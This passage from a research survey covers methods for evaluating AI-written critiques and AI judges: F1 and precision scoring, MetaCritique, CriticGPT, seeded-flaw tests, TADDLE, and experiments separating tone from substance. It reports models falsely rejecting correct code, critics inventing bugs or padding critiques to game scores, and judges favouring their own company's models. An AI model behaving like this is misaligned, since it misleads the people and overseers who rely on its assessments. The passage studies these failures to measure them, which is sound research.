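Few datasets include human critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained a second grading model to predict the reward when there was no human critique for comparison. When they left this predictor unchanged during training, it became less accurate as the critic's writing changed. It stayed accurate when they kept updating it on new critiques they could compare with human ones. A judge that passes a test before training may likewise fail later, once the critic writes in ways the test didn't include.

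Wang and colleagues trained one chatbot with the finished system and another with a grader that had learned only from right and wrong choices. Four model judges preferred the first chatbot's answers in 52% of comparisons and the second's in 39%. The first chatbot's answers were also shorter, so the finished system did not simply reward length.

The critiques also came to use severe words such as "unusable" and "incorrect" more often than critiques by the model trained only on choices, which relied more on words like "comprehensive" and "clear". The model that used the harsher words also wrote flawed critiques less often than other models of similar size. Severe vocabulary can therefore be a by-product of learning to find real faults, so its appearance in training doesn't necessarily mean that the critic has learned to impress the judge.

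Even with a check for repetition, F1 counts any point the human did not make as a mistake, including a valid one. A critic who reports both that the clinics differ and that the doctors know who got the drug would score lower than a critic who reports only the first flaw, if the human had noticed only that one. Training a critic on F1 could therefore teach it to leave out real flaws.

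## Checking each criticism against known flaws and sound work

A score for critiques should count a point as a mistake only when it is false, whether or not a human critic also made it. To do that, the judge has to compare each point with the target as well as with a reference critique. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, introduced a method of this kind, called MetaCritique, for critiques of chatbots' answers. It has three steps:

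1. GPT-4 writes its own answer to the question and a reference critique of the chatbot's answer.
2. GPT-4 splits the reference critique and the critique under review into the smallest statements that make sense alone.
3. A judge decides whether each statement in the critique under review is true, and whether that critique covers each statement in the reference. It writes out its reasoning for every decision.

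If the critique under review contains *c* statements and *t* of them are true, its precision is *t* / *c*. Recall is again the share of the reference that the critique covers. F1 now combines those two figures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

MetaCritique's formula removes the penalty that Wang and colleagues' F1 imposed for reporting a real flaw missing from the reference. Suppose the reference mentions only the clinics, and the critic adds that the doctors know who got the drug. If each flaw counts as one statement, the critic's F1 is 0.67 by Wang and colleagues' formula and 1 by MetaCritique's, though reporting the second flaw still doesn't raise the critic's score.

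Precision here measures only whether remarks are true, so a critic could raise it by adding a dozen true but useless remarks like "The plan measures recovery by fever." Recall limits how much this helps, because a critique that covers nothing in the reference has an F1 of 0 however many true remarks it makes.

Splitting a critique also limits how much tone can affect its score. Each of the four critiques of the pneumonia plan has an opening remark ("sloppy, amateurish" or "thoughtful") and three statements describing the flaw, its consequence and its severity. All three statements are true in the valid critiques and false in the empty ones. The opening remark is a matter of opinion, so a judge could accept or reject it.

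| Critique | Precision if the judge rejects the opening remark | Precision if the judge accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, harsh or polite | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Empty, harsh or polite | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The judge's opinion of the opening remark can change precision by only 0.25, while the rest of the critique changes it by 0.75. The harsh empty critique therefore can't outrank the polite valid one, provided that the judge gets the other three statements right. (Dropping such remarks before scoring would remove even that 0.25.)

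Sun and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could make these decisions. They used 100 questions, each with a faulty answer, one human critique and two critiques by models. Two students labelled the statements and a third checked their work. GPT-4 matched their labels on 88% to 89% of the decisions about truth and 85% to 87% of those about coverage. Another student, who labelled a sample of 100 statements, matched them about as often. When GPT-4 judged truth without first writing its own answer, it matched 86% of the labels for human critiques and 81% for the models' critiques.

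MetaCritique's F1 also correlated much better with the human scores than GPT-4's single score from 1 to 7 did. But Sun and colleagues calculated the human scores by applying the same formula to the students' labels for the same statements, so this comparison favoured MetaCritique. It doesn't show whether people who simply read the critiques would rank them the same way.

### Longer critiques and invented bugs

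A critic who makes more points usually finds more flaws but also makes more mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. Contractors then rated critiques from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether the critique caught the inserted bug, whether it omitted any severe problem, and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. Longer critiques tended to catch more bugs but were also more likely to contain invented bugs and nitpicks.

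McAleese and colleagues use two example critiques to show why they asked separate questions. The first correctly describes a serious bug but also contains a false claim, while the second contains two minor quibbles and no mistakes. The first has higher recall and the second has higher precision. Most programmers would probably prefer the first, although they would lose some time on the false claim.

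The researchers then built the choice into the system. For each piece of code, the system sampled 28 critiques and picked the one with the highest total:

total = *r* + *λn*

Here *r* is a trained model's prediction of how highly people would rate the critique, *n* is the number of passages of code it comments on, and *λ* sets how much each extra passage is worth. With a larger *λ*, the selected critiques comment on more of the code.

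Some contractors started their reviews from CriticGPT's comments, often deleting some of them. These human-model teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. The results are two years old, and newer critics may report fewer nonexistent bugs in reviews of the same length.

### Two critics with the same recall

An experiment that uses only flawed targets can't distinguish a perceptive critic from one who condemns everything. Suppose a harsh critic and a polite critic each review the same kind of set of 20 study plans, ten with a seeded flaw and ten flawless controls. Both find six of the seeded flaws, but the harsh critic alleges a major flaw in nine of the controls, while the polite critic does so in only one.

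| | Harsh critic | Polite critic |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (seeded flaws found) | 6/10 = 0.6 | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| False-alarm rate (controls accused) | 9/10 = 0.9 | 1/10 = 0.1 |
| Recall minus false-alarm rate | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Precision with 10 controls | 6/15 = 0.40 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| Precision with 90 controls | 6/87 = 0.07 | 6/15 = 0.40 |

The critics tie on the flawed plans, and a judge that mistook a harsh tone for rigour would rank the harsh critic first. The critics differ on the controls. On the difference in the third row, a perfect critic would score 1, a critic who never alleges anything would score 0, and a critic who accuses every plan couldn't score above 0 even if they found every seeded flaw. The harsh critic scores lower than either of the last two.

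The last two rows assume that neither critic makes any other allegation about the flawed plans. Precision depends on how many of the plans are sound. With 90 sound plans instead of ten and the same false-alarm rate, the polite critic's precision falls from 0.86 to 0.40, although the critic is no worse. Recall minus the false-alarm rate stays the same, so it is better for comparing results from different collections. Precision is more useful to an author, who wants to know how likely a given complaint is to be right.

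Subtracting one rate from the other treats a missed flaw and a false accusation as equally bad. An ethics committee might accept several false alarms to avoid missing one dangerous flaw, so it could give the false-alarm rate less weight. The polite critic would still score higher at any positive weight, because both critics have the same recall. Tone doesn't affect the score, so a rude critic with the same recall and one false alarm would also get 0.5.

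### How often models reject sound work

Some real models resemble the harsh critic. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on code in Verilog, a language engineers use to design computer chips. Each of its 114 pairs of modules had one correct module and one buggy module for the same specification. Most of the bugs were real mistakes that language models had made when trying to write the modules. A reviewing model saw the specification and one of the two modules, and had to call the module correct or buggy.

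The 12 reviewer models together rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted buggy ones 59 times. Eleven of the 12 missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. The table shows the same subtraction for five of the models.

| Model | Buggy modules flagged | Correct modules flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% | 0.95 |
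| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 13.2% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 28.9% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 41.2% | 0.32 |

A test with only buggy modules would have ranked GPT-4.1 slightly above Claude Haiku 5.5, even though GPT-4.1 rejected more than half of the correct modules. The best current models do well on both buggy and correct modules, so catching bugs doesn't require frequent false alarms.

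These figures also include cases where a model flagged a buggy module for the wrong reason. Mahmud therefore had other models check the explanations behind all 1,309 correct detections. About 94% of the explanations named the real bug, and those from the strongest reviewers almost always did. Llama flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the bug in only 41% of all buggy modules. If only those count as hits, Llama's score drops to about zero, because it also rejected 41% of the correct modules.

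Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found even more false alarms with older models and ordinary Python code. They paired correct and buggy solutions to more than 700 programming tasks and asked five models whether each solution met its requirements. When asked only for a yes or no, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct solutions in one collection, HumanEval. It rejected 59% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73% when it had to suggest a fix as well. In a larger collection, asking for an explanation cut the number of buggy solutions it accepted from 19 to none, but raised the number of correct ones it rejected from 184 to well over 300. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate for correct solutions on HumanEval rose much less, from 26% to 36%.

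In the prompts where asking for an explanation made the answers worse, the model gave its verdict first, so the explanation could not inform it. Mahmud tested the effect of order separately on three models. Putting the explanation before the verdict raised their accuracy by an average of eight percentage points, while asking for careful step-by-step reasoning after the verdict lowered it by one. When GPT-4.1 was asked to reason carefully before giving its verdict, its accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected fewer correct modules.

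The order doesn't explain why GPT-4o became so much stricter. One possible reason is that the longest prompt had instructions for a "no" answer but none for a "yes", which may have suggested to the model that there was a fault to find.

Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 false rejections. In nearly half (48%), the model claimed an error in the program's logic. In another 14% it invented a requirement, in 13% it alleged a mistake at the boundary of a range, and in 12% it misread the specification. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Most of the reasons therefore sounded like substantive criticism, much like the complaint that the pneumonia plan has no definition of recovery, and a judge would have had to check the code before dismissing them as nitpicking.

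The models in both experiments acted as critics, but a judge does a similar job when it checks a critique against the work being criticized. A judge that tends to find faults in sound work may also accept a critic's false claim of a fault. Neither study tested this, but if true, it would be a reason to measure the judge's own false alarms before trusting it to count a critic's.

False alarms are also common in peer review. In their 2025 paper *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues call a weakness misinformed if it rests on a false premise, and a question misinformed if the submission already answers it. They classified 15.2% of the weaknesses and 26.4% of the questions in reviews as misinformed. A judge that accepted every stated weakness would be wrong about roughly one in seven.

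### The limits of seeded flaws

The result of a seeded-flaw test depends on how researchers plant the flaws and on what other flaws the work being tested has. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 rewrite passages of machine-learning papers so that a central claim no longer held, which produced 713 flawed papers. Five models then ranked the passages most likely to contain an error. GPT-5 did best, with the seeded error among its top three passages in 19.2% of papers and among its top ten in 39.1%.

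Listing ten passages instead of three doubled GPT-5's success rate, and the scoring did not penalize the extra guesses. A model could list nine sound passages and one flawed one and still get full credit. This scoring suits Xi and colleagues' purpose, which is to direct a human reviewer to places worth checking. It would be a poor way to reward a critic, for the same reason that training on recall alone went wrong.

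How many flaws a critic finds also depends on its instructions. Xi and colleagues describe a small 2023 experiment in which Liu and Shah planted an error by hand in each of 13 papers. The models they tested mostly missed the errors when asked to review the papers, but did better when asked specifically to look for errors. A critic with low recall in a general review may therefore still be able to detect the flaws it missed.

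#### Planted flaws can be easier or harder than real ones

In 42 of his chip designs, Mahmud compared real bugs with artificial ones made by a single change, such as swapping one operator for another. In 504 reviews of each kind, the models missed real bugs 28 times and artificial ones nine times. He suggests that artificial bugs are easier to spot because a swapped operator changes one visible symbol, whereas a real bug by a language model sits in code that the model wrote to look right. Both comparisons used the same correct modules, and the models rejected about the same share each time (22% and 21%).

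By contrast, McAleese and colleagues found that their inserted bugs were harder for people to spot than naturally occurring ones, and more severe on average. The two results are compatible. The contractors who inserted the bugs were trying to fool an AI critic and had to check that it missed each bug at least some of the time, which nobody did for the swapped operators. Also, a person had already caught the natural bugs in the comparison, so they were probably easier to spot than most. Recall on seeded flaws can therefore overestimate or underestimate recall on real ones.

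Instead of planting flaws, researchers could use papers that their authors withdrew. But Xi and colleagues point out that withdrawal notes often don't specify the error. One team used such papers, along with public comments on published ones, and found 91 errors in 83 papers after checking them by hand.

#### Controls may contain real flaws

Xi and colleagues used only papers that a major conference had accepted, so that a model would be less likely to lose credit for finding a real error. But accepted papers can still contain errors, and careful human checks can miss them. CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless.

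How much this matters depends on what counts as a false alarm. Under a narrow definition, only a report of the seeded flaw in a control counts. Unplanted flaws then don't affect the count, but neither do any other invented flaws, including the complaint about the definition of recovery. Under the broad definition, which the example of the two critics used, any allegation of a major flaw in a control counts. That catches invented flaws, but it also penalizes a critic who correctly points out that the doctors know who got the drug.

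The broad definition is more useful if somebody checks the allegations by hand. Suppose three of the harsh critic's nine allegations turn out to be correct. Those three plans are no longer valid controls, and the critic has wrongly accused six of the remaining seven. The false-alarm rate falls only from 0.90 to 0.86.

The opposite error also occurs, when a "flawed" target turns out to be sound. Mahmud found that in six of his initial 120 pairs of modules, the "buggy" module worked correctly but had failed its test because of quirks in the simulation software. He removed those six pairs, which accounted for half of the models' apparent misses (59 of 118). Several models had appeared to have a blind spot for one type of bug, but nine of the 12 models missed none of the remaining examples of that type.

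#### A judge still has to match points to flaws

Even with a perfect list of seeded flaws, somebody has to decide whether a critic has found them. A critic who writes "The two groups of patients are not comparable" may have noticed the difference between the clinics or may be guessing. Whether that counts as a hit depends on how strict the judge is.

Mahmud's check of explanations shows how well current models do this. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged whether an explanation named the real bug, named a false one or was too vague to tell. They were given the specification, both modules and the output of the failed test, but not the name of the model that wrote the explanation. They agreed on 93% of cases. Most explanations were correct, so the two would often have agreed by chance, and their kappa, which corrects for this, was a more modest 0.54. Both judged explanations from their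 own company's models more favorably, Claude by up to nine percentage points.

A third model settled the disagreements, and a person reviewed the 50 explanations labelled as false and confirmed 48 of them. The person did not review the ones labelled as correct, so we don't know how often the judges accepted a wrong explanation. That error is more worrying here than rejecting a correct one, because a judge influenced by a confident tone could read a vague complaint generously and match it to a flaw. Tone would then affect the score even though the scoring formula ignores it.

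A written description of the flaw seems to help people judge critiques too. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more about which critique was better when they had a description of the bug. This was one of the researchers' reasons for planting bugs, since preferences also depended on style and contractors could struggle to verify obscure claims.

### Labelling hostility and errors separately

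An editor may want to know about a review's tone as well as its accuracy, but precision and recall don't measure tone. Duan and Li (2026) label the two separately in *TADDLE*. They had four language models review 50 papers submitted to the ICLR conference, each in nine different roles. Three of the roles were competent reviewers and six had a particular defect, such as hostility, misreading the paper or making claims without support. Eighteen experts rated the resulting 1,800 reviews from 1 to 5 and gave every review that scored below 4 one or more of six defect labels, based on its text rather than the role the model had played.

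Two experts independently labelled 90 of the reviews. They agreed almost perfectly on which reviews were hostile (a kappa of 0.94) and fairly well on which made unsubstantiated claims (0.70). They agreed much less on which reviews misread the paper (0.38), even though they could consult it. So it may be far easier to establish that a critic was rude than that they were wrong. But the figure for hostility comes from only nine hostile reviews, and one role in nine was written to be hostile, so the experts may have been spotting an obvious caricature.

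Unlike the four critiques of the pneumonia plan, the data don't isolate tone. Duan and Li told the hostile reviewer to overstate flaws as well as to use dismissive language, so tone and severity changed together. Their rating scale also requires a review to be free of hostility to score 4 or 5, so a rude review would count as deficient even if every point in it were valid, and only the labels would show why.

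#### How the detector works

TADDLE itself is a system that predicts the experts' judgments. A language model breaks the review into factual claims, opinions and expressions of attitude, and sends them to four tools:

- VERIFY compares the claims with the full paper and, if necessary, with other literature.
- CORRECT classifies any errors that VERIFY finds.
- COMPLETE checks whether each criticism suggests something that the authors could do about it.
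- TRANSFORM looks for bias and hostile wording.

Duan and Li trained a smaller model on the experts' labels to determine whether a review is deficient and in what way. The model takes the tools' reports, the paper and the review as input.

The first model's instructions mix tone with substance. They define an unprofessional review partly as one that uses harsh language "with no substantive academic criticism". The experts' guidelines don't require substantive criticism to be absent. They list dismissive or condescending phrasing, belittling the paper's contributions, and presenting subjective disagreement as objective failure. The model's instructions also rank hostility above factual error, so a sentence that is both rude and false is labeled only as hostile. The trained model makes the final decision and may correct for this, but its evidence comes from tools that follow those rules.

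Duan and Li tested TADDLE on 90 reviews of ten new papers. The reviews came from a model whose work they had not used in training, and the experts had judged 28 of them deficient and 62 adequate. The table compares TADDLE with three alternatives: Longformer, a small, older language model trained on the same reviews as TADDLE; GLM 4.7, a large model given seven labelled examples; and, in the last row, a simple statistical model from an earlier project, RottenReviews. The middle column is calculated from the accuracy and recall that Duan and Li report.

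| System | Deficient reviews flagged | Adequate reviews flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TADDLE | 75% | 3% | 0.72 |
| Longformer | 53% | 3% | 0.50 |
| GLM 4.7 | 79% | 40% | 0.38 |
| RottenReviews regression | 93% | 95% | −0.02 |

Ranking these systems by recall would almost reverse their order. The model with the highest recall flagged nearly everything. GLM 4.7 found slightly more of the deficient reviews than TADDLE did, but it also flagged 25 of the 62 adequate ones. TADDLE's lead over Longformer was not statistically significant on such a small test.

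TADDLE was much less reliable at identifying specific defects in a review than at deciding whether the review was deficient at all. Its F1 was between 0.43 and 0.50 on the first task, depending on the method of averaging, and 0.82 on the second. When Duan and Li removed one tool at a time, removing TRANSFORM lowered the 0.82 the most, to 0.68. Removing VERIFY, the main fact-checking tool, lowered it to 0.74. The system seems to rely more on assessing bias and tone than on checking facts, which is reasonable when hostile reviews count as deficient by definition but would be a weakness in a system meant to find out whether a rude critic is right.

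#### Surface features and model-written reviews

The earlier project did much better on human reviews. For *RottenReviews*, Ebrahimi, Sadeghian and colleagues collected ratings of 753 reviews from two journals and two conferences, and calculated simple features of each review, such as its length, politeness and number of questions. Length had a rank correlation of 0.51 with people's ratings of overall quality, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.22 for readability and 0.18 for politeness. Simple statistical models that combined the features predicted the ratings with a correlation above 0.45, compared with about 0.38 for GPT-4o when it judged the reviews directly.

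Length alone did about as well as all the features together. Goldberg and colleagues' padding trial suggests that some of this correlation reflects the raters' preference for long reviews. The raters and GPT-4o received only each paper's title and abstract with its reviews, so neither could check most of the criticism. The simple models therefore learned to predict how good a review looks to someone who hasn't read the paper.

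The politeness figure is weak evidence about tone. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured politeness with a language model trained for the purpose, and also asked the raters how polite each review was. The two measures had a correlation of −0.01, so the automatic one did not capture what these raters meant by politeness.

Duan and Li retrained these statistical models on their own machine-written reviews, and none of them worked. The regression had an F1 of 0.46, slightly below the 0.47 from flagging every review, and another model never flagged anything. They think the models failed because careless human reviews tend to be short and vague, while a language model that has misread a paper still writes a long, fluent and specific review.

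Part of the failure may come from how they generated the reviews. They required every review to have the same four sections, with no more than four points in each, which would have removed much of the variation in length that the simple models depended on. The regression also had to sort reviews into deficient and adequate instead of predicting a rating. But the explanation fits the empty critiques of the pneumonia plan, which counting words, questions or polite phrases would not expose.

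## Testing whether a judge responds to tone or to substance

To find out why a judge prefers one critique to another, researchers have to change one property of a critique at a time and see how its score changes. Checking a critic's points against known flaws shows how good the critic is, but it doesn't explain the judge's preference. For tone, the obvious experiment is to take the four critiques of the pneumonia plan (harsh or polite, valid or empty) and write a similar set for many other targets. Researchers who changed the wording of papers, summaries and game dialogue have already met most of the practical problems, and some of their solutions would work here.

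### Writing critiques that differ only in tone

The researchers first need a target with a seeded flaw and two neutrally worded complaints about the target, one true and one false. The complaints should be equally specific and about the same length, and should describe their flaws as equally serious. A person or a model then writes a harsh and a polite version of each complaint.

Both versions need the same hedges, because a hedge can be part of the critic's claim. In their Werewolf study, Li and colleagues dropped apologetic politeness from the main experiment because it works mostly by hedging, and hints because they lost the meaning. That left bald and friendly wording to compare. They replayed days from 30 games with one speaker's remarks reworded, and neither style clearly changed how much the other players, all language models, trusted the speaker. In an exploratory analysis, consistently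 friendly speakers lost 0.08 points of trust on a ten-point scale. Tone therefore doesn't always matter to a language model. But a bald remark is much milder than an insult, and the players were deciding whom to vote out, not grading criticism.

Equalizing the length is hard because filler often makes a claim of its own. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a model to pad scientific sentences without changing what they claimed. The model added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something the evidence may not support. In 67% of the first 46 padded sentences, most human annotators thought the amount claimed had changed. Revising the instructions three times did not stop the model, but an automatic filter for a fixed list of phrases reduced the figure to 11%. For critiques, it is probably safer to shorten the longer version than to pad the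 shorter one.

A model that rewrites a critique usually changes more than its tone. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, study this problem in reward models, which supply scores during training. When they asked GPT-4o to change only the sentiment of a text, it nearly always corrected the typos too, so comparing the original with the rewrite would measure the effects of both changes together. They solve this by having the model rewrite the text again, back to its original sentiment, and comparing the two rewrites.

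Suppose *y* is a harsh critique, *p* is its polite rewrite, *h* is the result of making *p* harsh again, and *s* is the judge's score. The two ways of estimating the effect of harshness are:

- One rewrite: *s*(*y*) − *s*(*p*)
- Two rewrites: *s*(*h*) − *s*(*p*)

In an invented example, a judge adds 1.0 point for a harsh tone and 0.5 for correcting typos. The harsh original, which has typos, scores 7.0. A polite rewrite without the typos scores 6.5, and a harsh rewrite without them scores 7.5. Comparing the original with the polite rewrite gives an effect of 0.5 for harshness, half the true effect, because the rewrite also gained 0.5 for the corrected typos. Comparing the two rewrites gives the true effect of 1.0, since they differ only in tone.

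The second method works if the side effects are the same in both directions and simply add to the score. The first condition could easily fail for criticism. In the test of hostile reviews, GPT-4o changed "limited" to "fatally flawed" when it made a review harsher, and a model asked for politeness might well change "fatal" to "limited". Comparing two rewrites doesn't cancel a change in severity that always accompanies the change in tone, but it does remove differences between human and machine writing, which that test could not separate from tone. Having one model write both versions from the same neutral draft should have much the same benefit.

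### Confirming that the content stayed the same

People who don't know which version was written first then compare the harsh and polite versions of each complaint. They should say whether the two differ in anything except tone, and which is harsher, because a pair is a poor test if nobody notices the difference in tone. Chen and colleagues required their annotators to quote the words that went beyond the evidence, which made disagreements easier to examine.

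If the raters find a difference in content, the researchers should rewrite the critique or drop all four critiques of that target. Li and colleagues delivered the original wording whenever a rewrite failed their automatic check twice. This kept the game going, but it made the conditions more alike and so weakened the effect they wanted to measure.

Automatic checks can save work if researchers test them first. In a pilot, Li and colleagues built 315 rewrites to test their check. Some deliberately changed a target, a reason or a degree of certainty, while others preserved everything. The check classified at least 97.8% of each kind correctly.

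A general similarity score is not enough to show that a rewrite kept the original's meaning. Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared each rewritten paper with its original using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The confident versions scored 0.999 and the hesitant ones 0.998, although the stricter check of factual consistency showed a clear gap between them. A similarity score would be even less useful for a critique, where changing "treated" to "untreated" can make a true complaint false while leaving almost all the text unchanged.

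### Collecting the scores

The judge receives the target and one critique in a fresh conversation, so it can't compare the critique with the others. The instructions shouldn't mention politeness or rigour. They should be the same every time, including in tone, because *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* found that one of eight judges changed its strictness a lot when the instructions became more or less polite.

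Scoring critiques separately also avoids making a judge choose between two equally good ones. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave judges pairs of summaries that a model had written to say the same thing in different words. The judges could call a tie but almost never did when asked for a direct verdict. Making one summary more assertive raised its share of the verdicts by about 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the judge. The five judges were small models and the paper reports no confidence intervals, so the exact figures matter less than how rarely the judges called ties. Researchers who also want pairwise verdicts should show every pair in both orders.

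Judges can also score the same text differently each time. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each model review ten papers ten times, the standard deviation of a single paper's scores was about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the Werewolf games, replaying a day with the same wording changed 14% to 16% of the votes, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. Researchers therefore need to score each critique several times, in random order, and measure how much the scores vary when nothing has changed.

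Using several judges guards against mistaking one model's behavior for a general pattern. Chen and colleagues also used models from different families to write, check and judge the edits, so no model assessed its own family's work.

An experiment that finds no tone effect may be too weak to detect one. Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked for this problem after their judges showed no clear preference between native and non-native English. The researchers told three of the judges to give substantial weight to linguistic style and repeated the test on 126 papers. GPT-5.5 then preferred the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 4.3 times as often, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 2.2 times. The original rewrites had therefore differed enough for a biased judge to respond. In the critique experiment, researchers could tell a judge to reward forceful language and see whether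 the harsh versions do better.

Finally, the analysis has to treat each target as one unit. Four critiques of the same study plan share the plan's difficulty and the obviousness of its flaw, so scoring each critique ten times gives 40 scores but only one plan's worth of evidence about other plans. The researchers should calculate each effect within a target, average the effects over targets, and get confidence intervals by resampling whole targets. Li and colleagues did the equivalent by resampling whole games.

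### The tone effect and the validity effect

Suppose a judge scores critiques from 1 to 10 and the experiment produces these invented averages.

| | Harsh | Polite | Gain from harshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | 8.0 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| **Empty** | 7.0 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| **Gain from validity** | 1.0 | 2.6 | |

Let *a* be the average for harsh valid critiques, *b* for polite valid ones, *c* for harsh empty ones and *d* for polite empty ones. The tone effect *T* is the average gain from harshness, and the validity effect *V* is the average gain from being valid:

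- *T* = ½[(*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*)] = ½(1.6 + 3.2) = 2.4
- *V* = ½[(*a* − *c*) + (*b* − *d*)] = ½(1.0 + 2.6) = 1.8

The interaction is the difference between the two gains from harshness:

- *I* = (*a* − *b*) − (*c* − *d*) = 1.6 − 3.2 = −1.6

It is negative because harshness helps an empty critique twice as much as a valid one. Put the other way round, this judge adds 2.6 points for validity when critics are polite but only 1.0 when they are harsh, so a harsh tone makes it worse at telling good criticism from bad. (Some of an interaction like this can come from the scale, since a critique that already scores 8 has less room to gain.)

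The error that matters most is ranking the harsh empty critique above the polite valid one. Subtracting *V* from *T* gives exactly that gap:

*T* − *V* = ½[(*a* − *b* + *c* − *d*) − (*a* − *c* + *b* − *d*)] = ½(2*c* − 2*b*) = *c* − *b*

In the example, 2.4 − 1.8 = 0.6, which is also 7.0 − 6.4. This judge therefore makes the error on average, as will any judge whose tone effect exceeds its validity effect. The interaction doesn't affect this because *a* and *d* cancel out.

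A judge can also make the opposite error and prefer a polite empty critique to a harsh valid one. Adding the effects gives *T* + *V* = *a* − *d*, the lead of the harsh valid critique over the polite empty one. If a judge penalizes harshness so heavily that *T* is −2.4 while *V* is still 1.8, the polite empty critique wins by 0.6. To avoid both errors on average, a judge needs *V* to be larger than the absolute value of *T*. The negative case matters because several of the older judges penalized angry answers.

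Macharla Vasu and colleagues made a similar comparison between two features of style. They rewrote 126 papers in all four combinations of native or non-native phrasing and confident or hesitant wording. All six judges favoured the confident non-native version more often than the hesitant native one, and the preference was statistically significant for four of them. Confidence therefore outweighed native phrasing. But neither feature should have affected the scores, so the experiment couldn't show whether style also outweighs substance.

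Very different patterns of scores can produce an average gap of 0.6. The judge might score the harsh empty critique 0.6 higher on every plan, or 3.0 higher on half the plans and 1.8 lower on the rest, perhaps because some flaws are easy to verify. The researchers should therefore also report how often the harsh empty critique scores higher. They need a fair number of plans as well. If the gap has a standard deviation of 2 points across plans, an experiment with 50 plans has a margin of error of about 0.55, which is barely small enough to distinguish 0.6 from zero.

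The comparison between *T* and *V* also depends on the critiques chosen. A savage insult will tend to produce a larger *T* than a curt opening would, and a fatal flaw will tend to produce a larger *V* than a trivial one would. One set of critiques is therefore too little evidence to conclude that tone matters more than substance to a judge. Testing two levels of harshness and two levels of flaw severity would show how much the result depends on those choices.

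### Invariance and sensitivity

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* describes judges by how often their verdicts change, not by the size of the change. Chen and colleagues start from two kinds of edit. One kind leaves the correct verdict as it was, and a good judge should leave its verdict alone too. The other kind changes the correct verdict, and a good judge should change its verdict as well. If *J*(*x*) is the judge's verdict on a text *x*, and *x*′ is the edited text, then:

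- Invariance *S* = the probability that *J*(*x*′) = *J*(*x*) when the edit should not matter
- Sensitivity *R* = the probability that *J*(*x*′) ≠ *J*(*x*) when the edit should matter

For critiques judged on validity, changing harsh to polite is the first kind of edit and changing valid to empty is the second.

A judge can score perfectly on either measure and still be useless. One that calls every critique sound has an *S* of 1 and an *R* of 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has an *S* of 0 and an *R* of 1. Averaging doesn't help, because both judges get 0.5. Chen and colleagues also prove that every combination of *S* and *R* is possible, so we can't infer whether a judge would react to a false claim from the fact that it ignores length, order and formatting.

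Both measures depend on the judge's cutoff between sound and unsound critiques. If the four invented averages were scores for a single plan, a judge that counted 5 or more as sound would accept everything except the polite empty critique, and *S* and *R* would both be 0.5. With a cutoff of 6.7, it would sort critiques entirely by tone, accepting both harsh ones and rejecting both polite ones, and *S* and *R* would both be 0. Chen and colleagues therefore asked each judge for a grade, applied their own cutoffs, and compared judges at cutoffs that kept *S* at 0.90 or more.

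#### Edits to scientific claims

Chen and colleagues tested whether judges could tell when a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. They edited sentences either to cover more cases, which they call a change of scope, or to make the same claim more forcefully, which they call a change of strength. The examples in the table are invented and start from the sentence "In some adults treated early, the drug may have shortened recovery from pneumonia." The last column gives the share of cases in which an edit changed the verdict, averaged over seven judges.

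| Edit | Example | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | | |
| Extend to a neighbouring subject | "pneumonia" becomes "chest infections" | 45% |
| Strengthen a quantifier | "some adults" becomes "all adults" | 45% |
| Turn one observation into a general fact | "may have shortened" becomes "may shorten" | 36% |
| Widen the population | "adults" becomes "patients" | 30% |
| **Strength** | | |
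| Remove a condition | "treated early" disappears | 38% |
| Add an intensifier | "shortened" becomes "markedly shortened" | 24% |
| Remove a hedge | "may have shortened" becomes "shortened" | 21% |
| **No change in the claim** | | |
| Reorder the clauses | "The drug may have…" comes first | 8% |
| Make the wording more formal | "shortened" becomes "reduced the duration of" | 5% |
| Change the formatting | The sentence becomes a bullet point | 3% |

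To judge which edits changed the claim, three annotators independently compared all 478 pairs of sentences with the evidence, without knowing which sentence was the original or what kind of edit had been made. They agreed with one another 85% of the time. Chen and colleagues kept an edit only if most annotators saw the intended change, or saw none where none was intended. That left 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the claim and 96 of the 190 meant to preserve it.

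The researchers had good reason not to leave this decision to a model. In an earlier version of the study, a model had to confirm that each edit made the claim broader or stronger. It rejected all 12 of the edits to strength that Chen and colleagues had verified, each time on the grounds that the wording had changed but not in a way that mattered. Keeping only the edits that a model confirmed would have made the judges look better than they were.

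At the chosen cutoffs, the seven judges kept their verdict after about 19 in 20 harmless edits (average *S* of 0.945), but changed it after only about a third of the edits that should have changed it (average *R* of 0.319). Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, with an *R* of 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout was the least, with 0.093.

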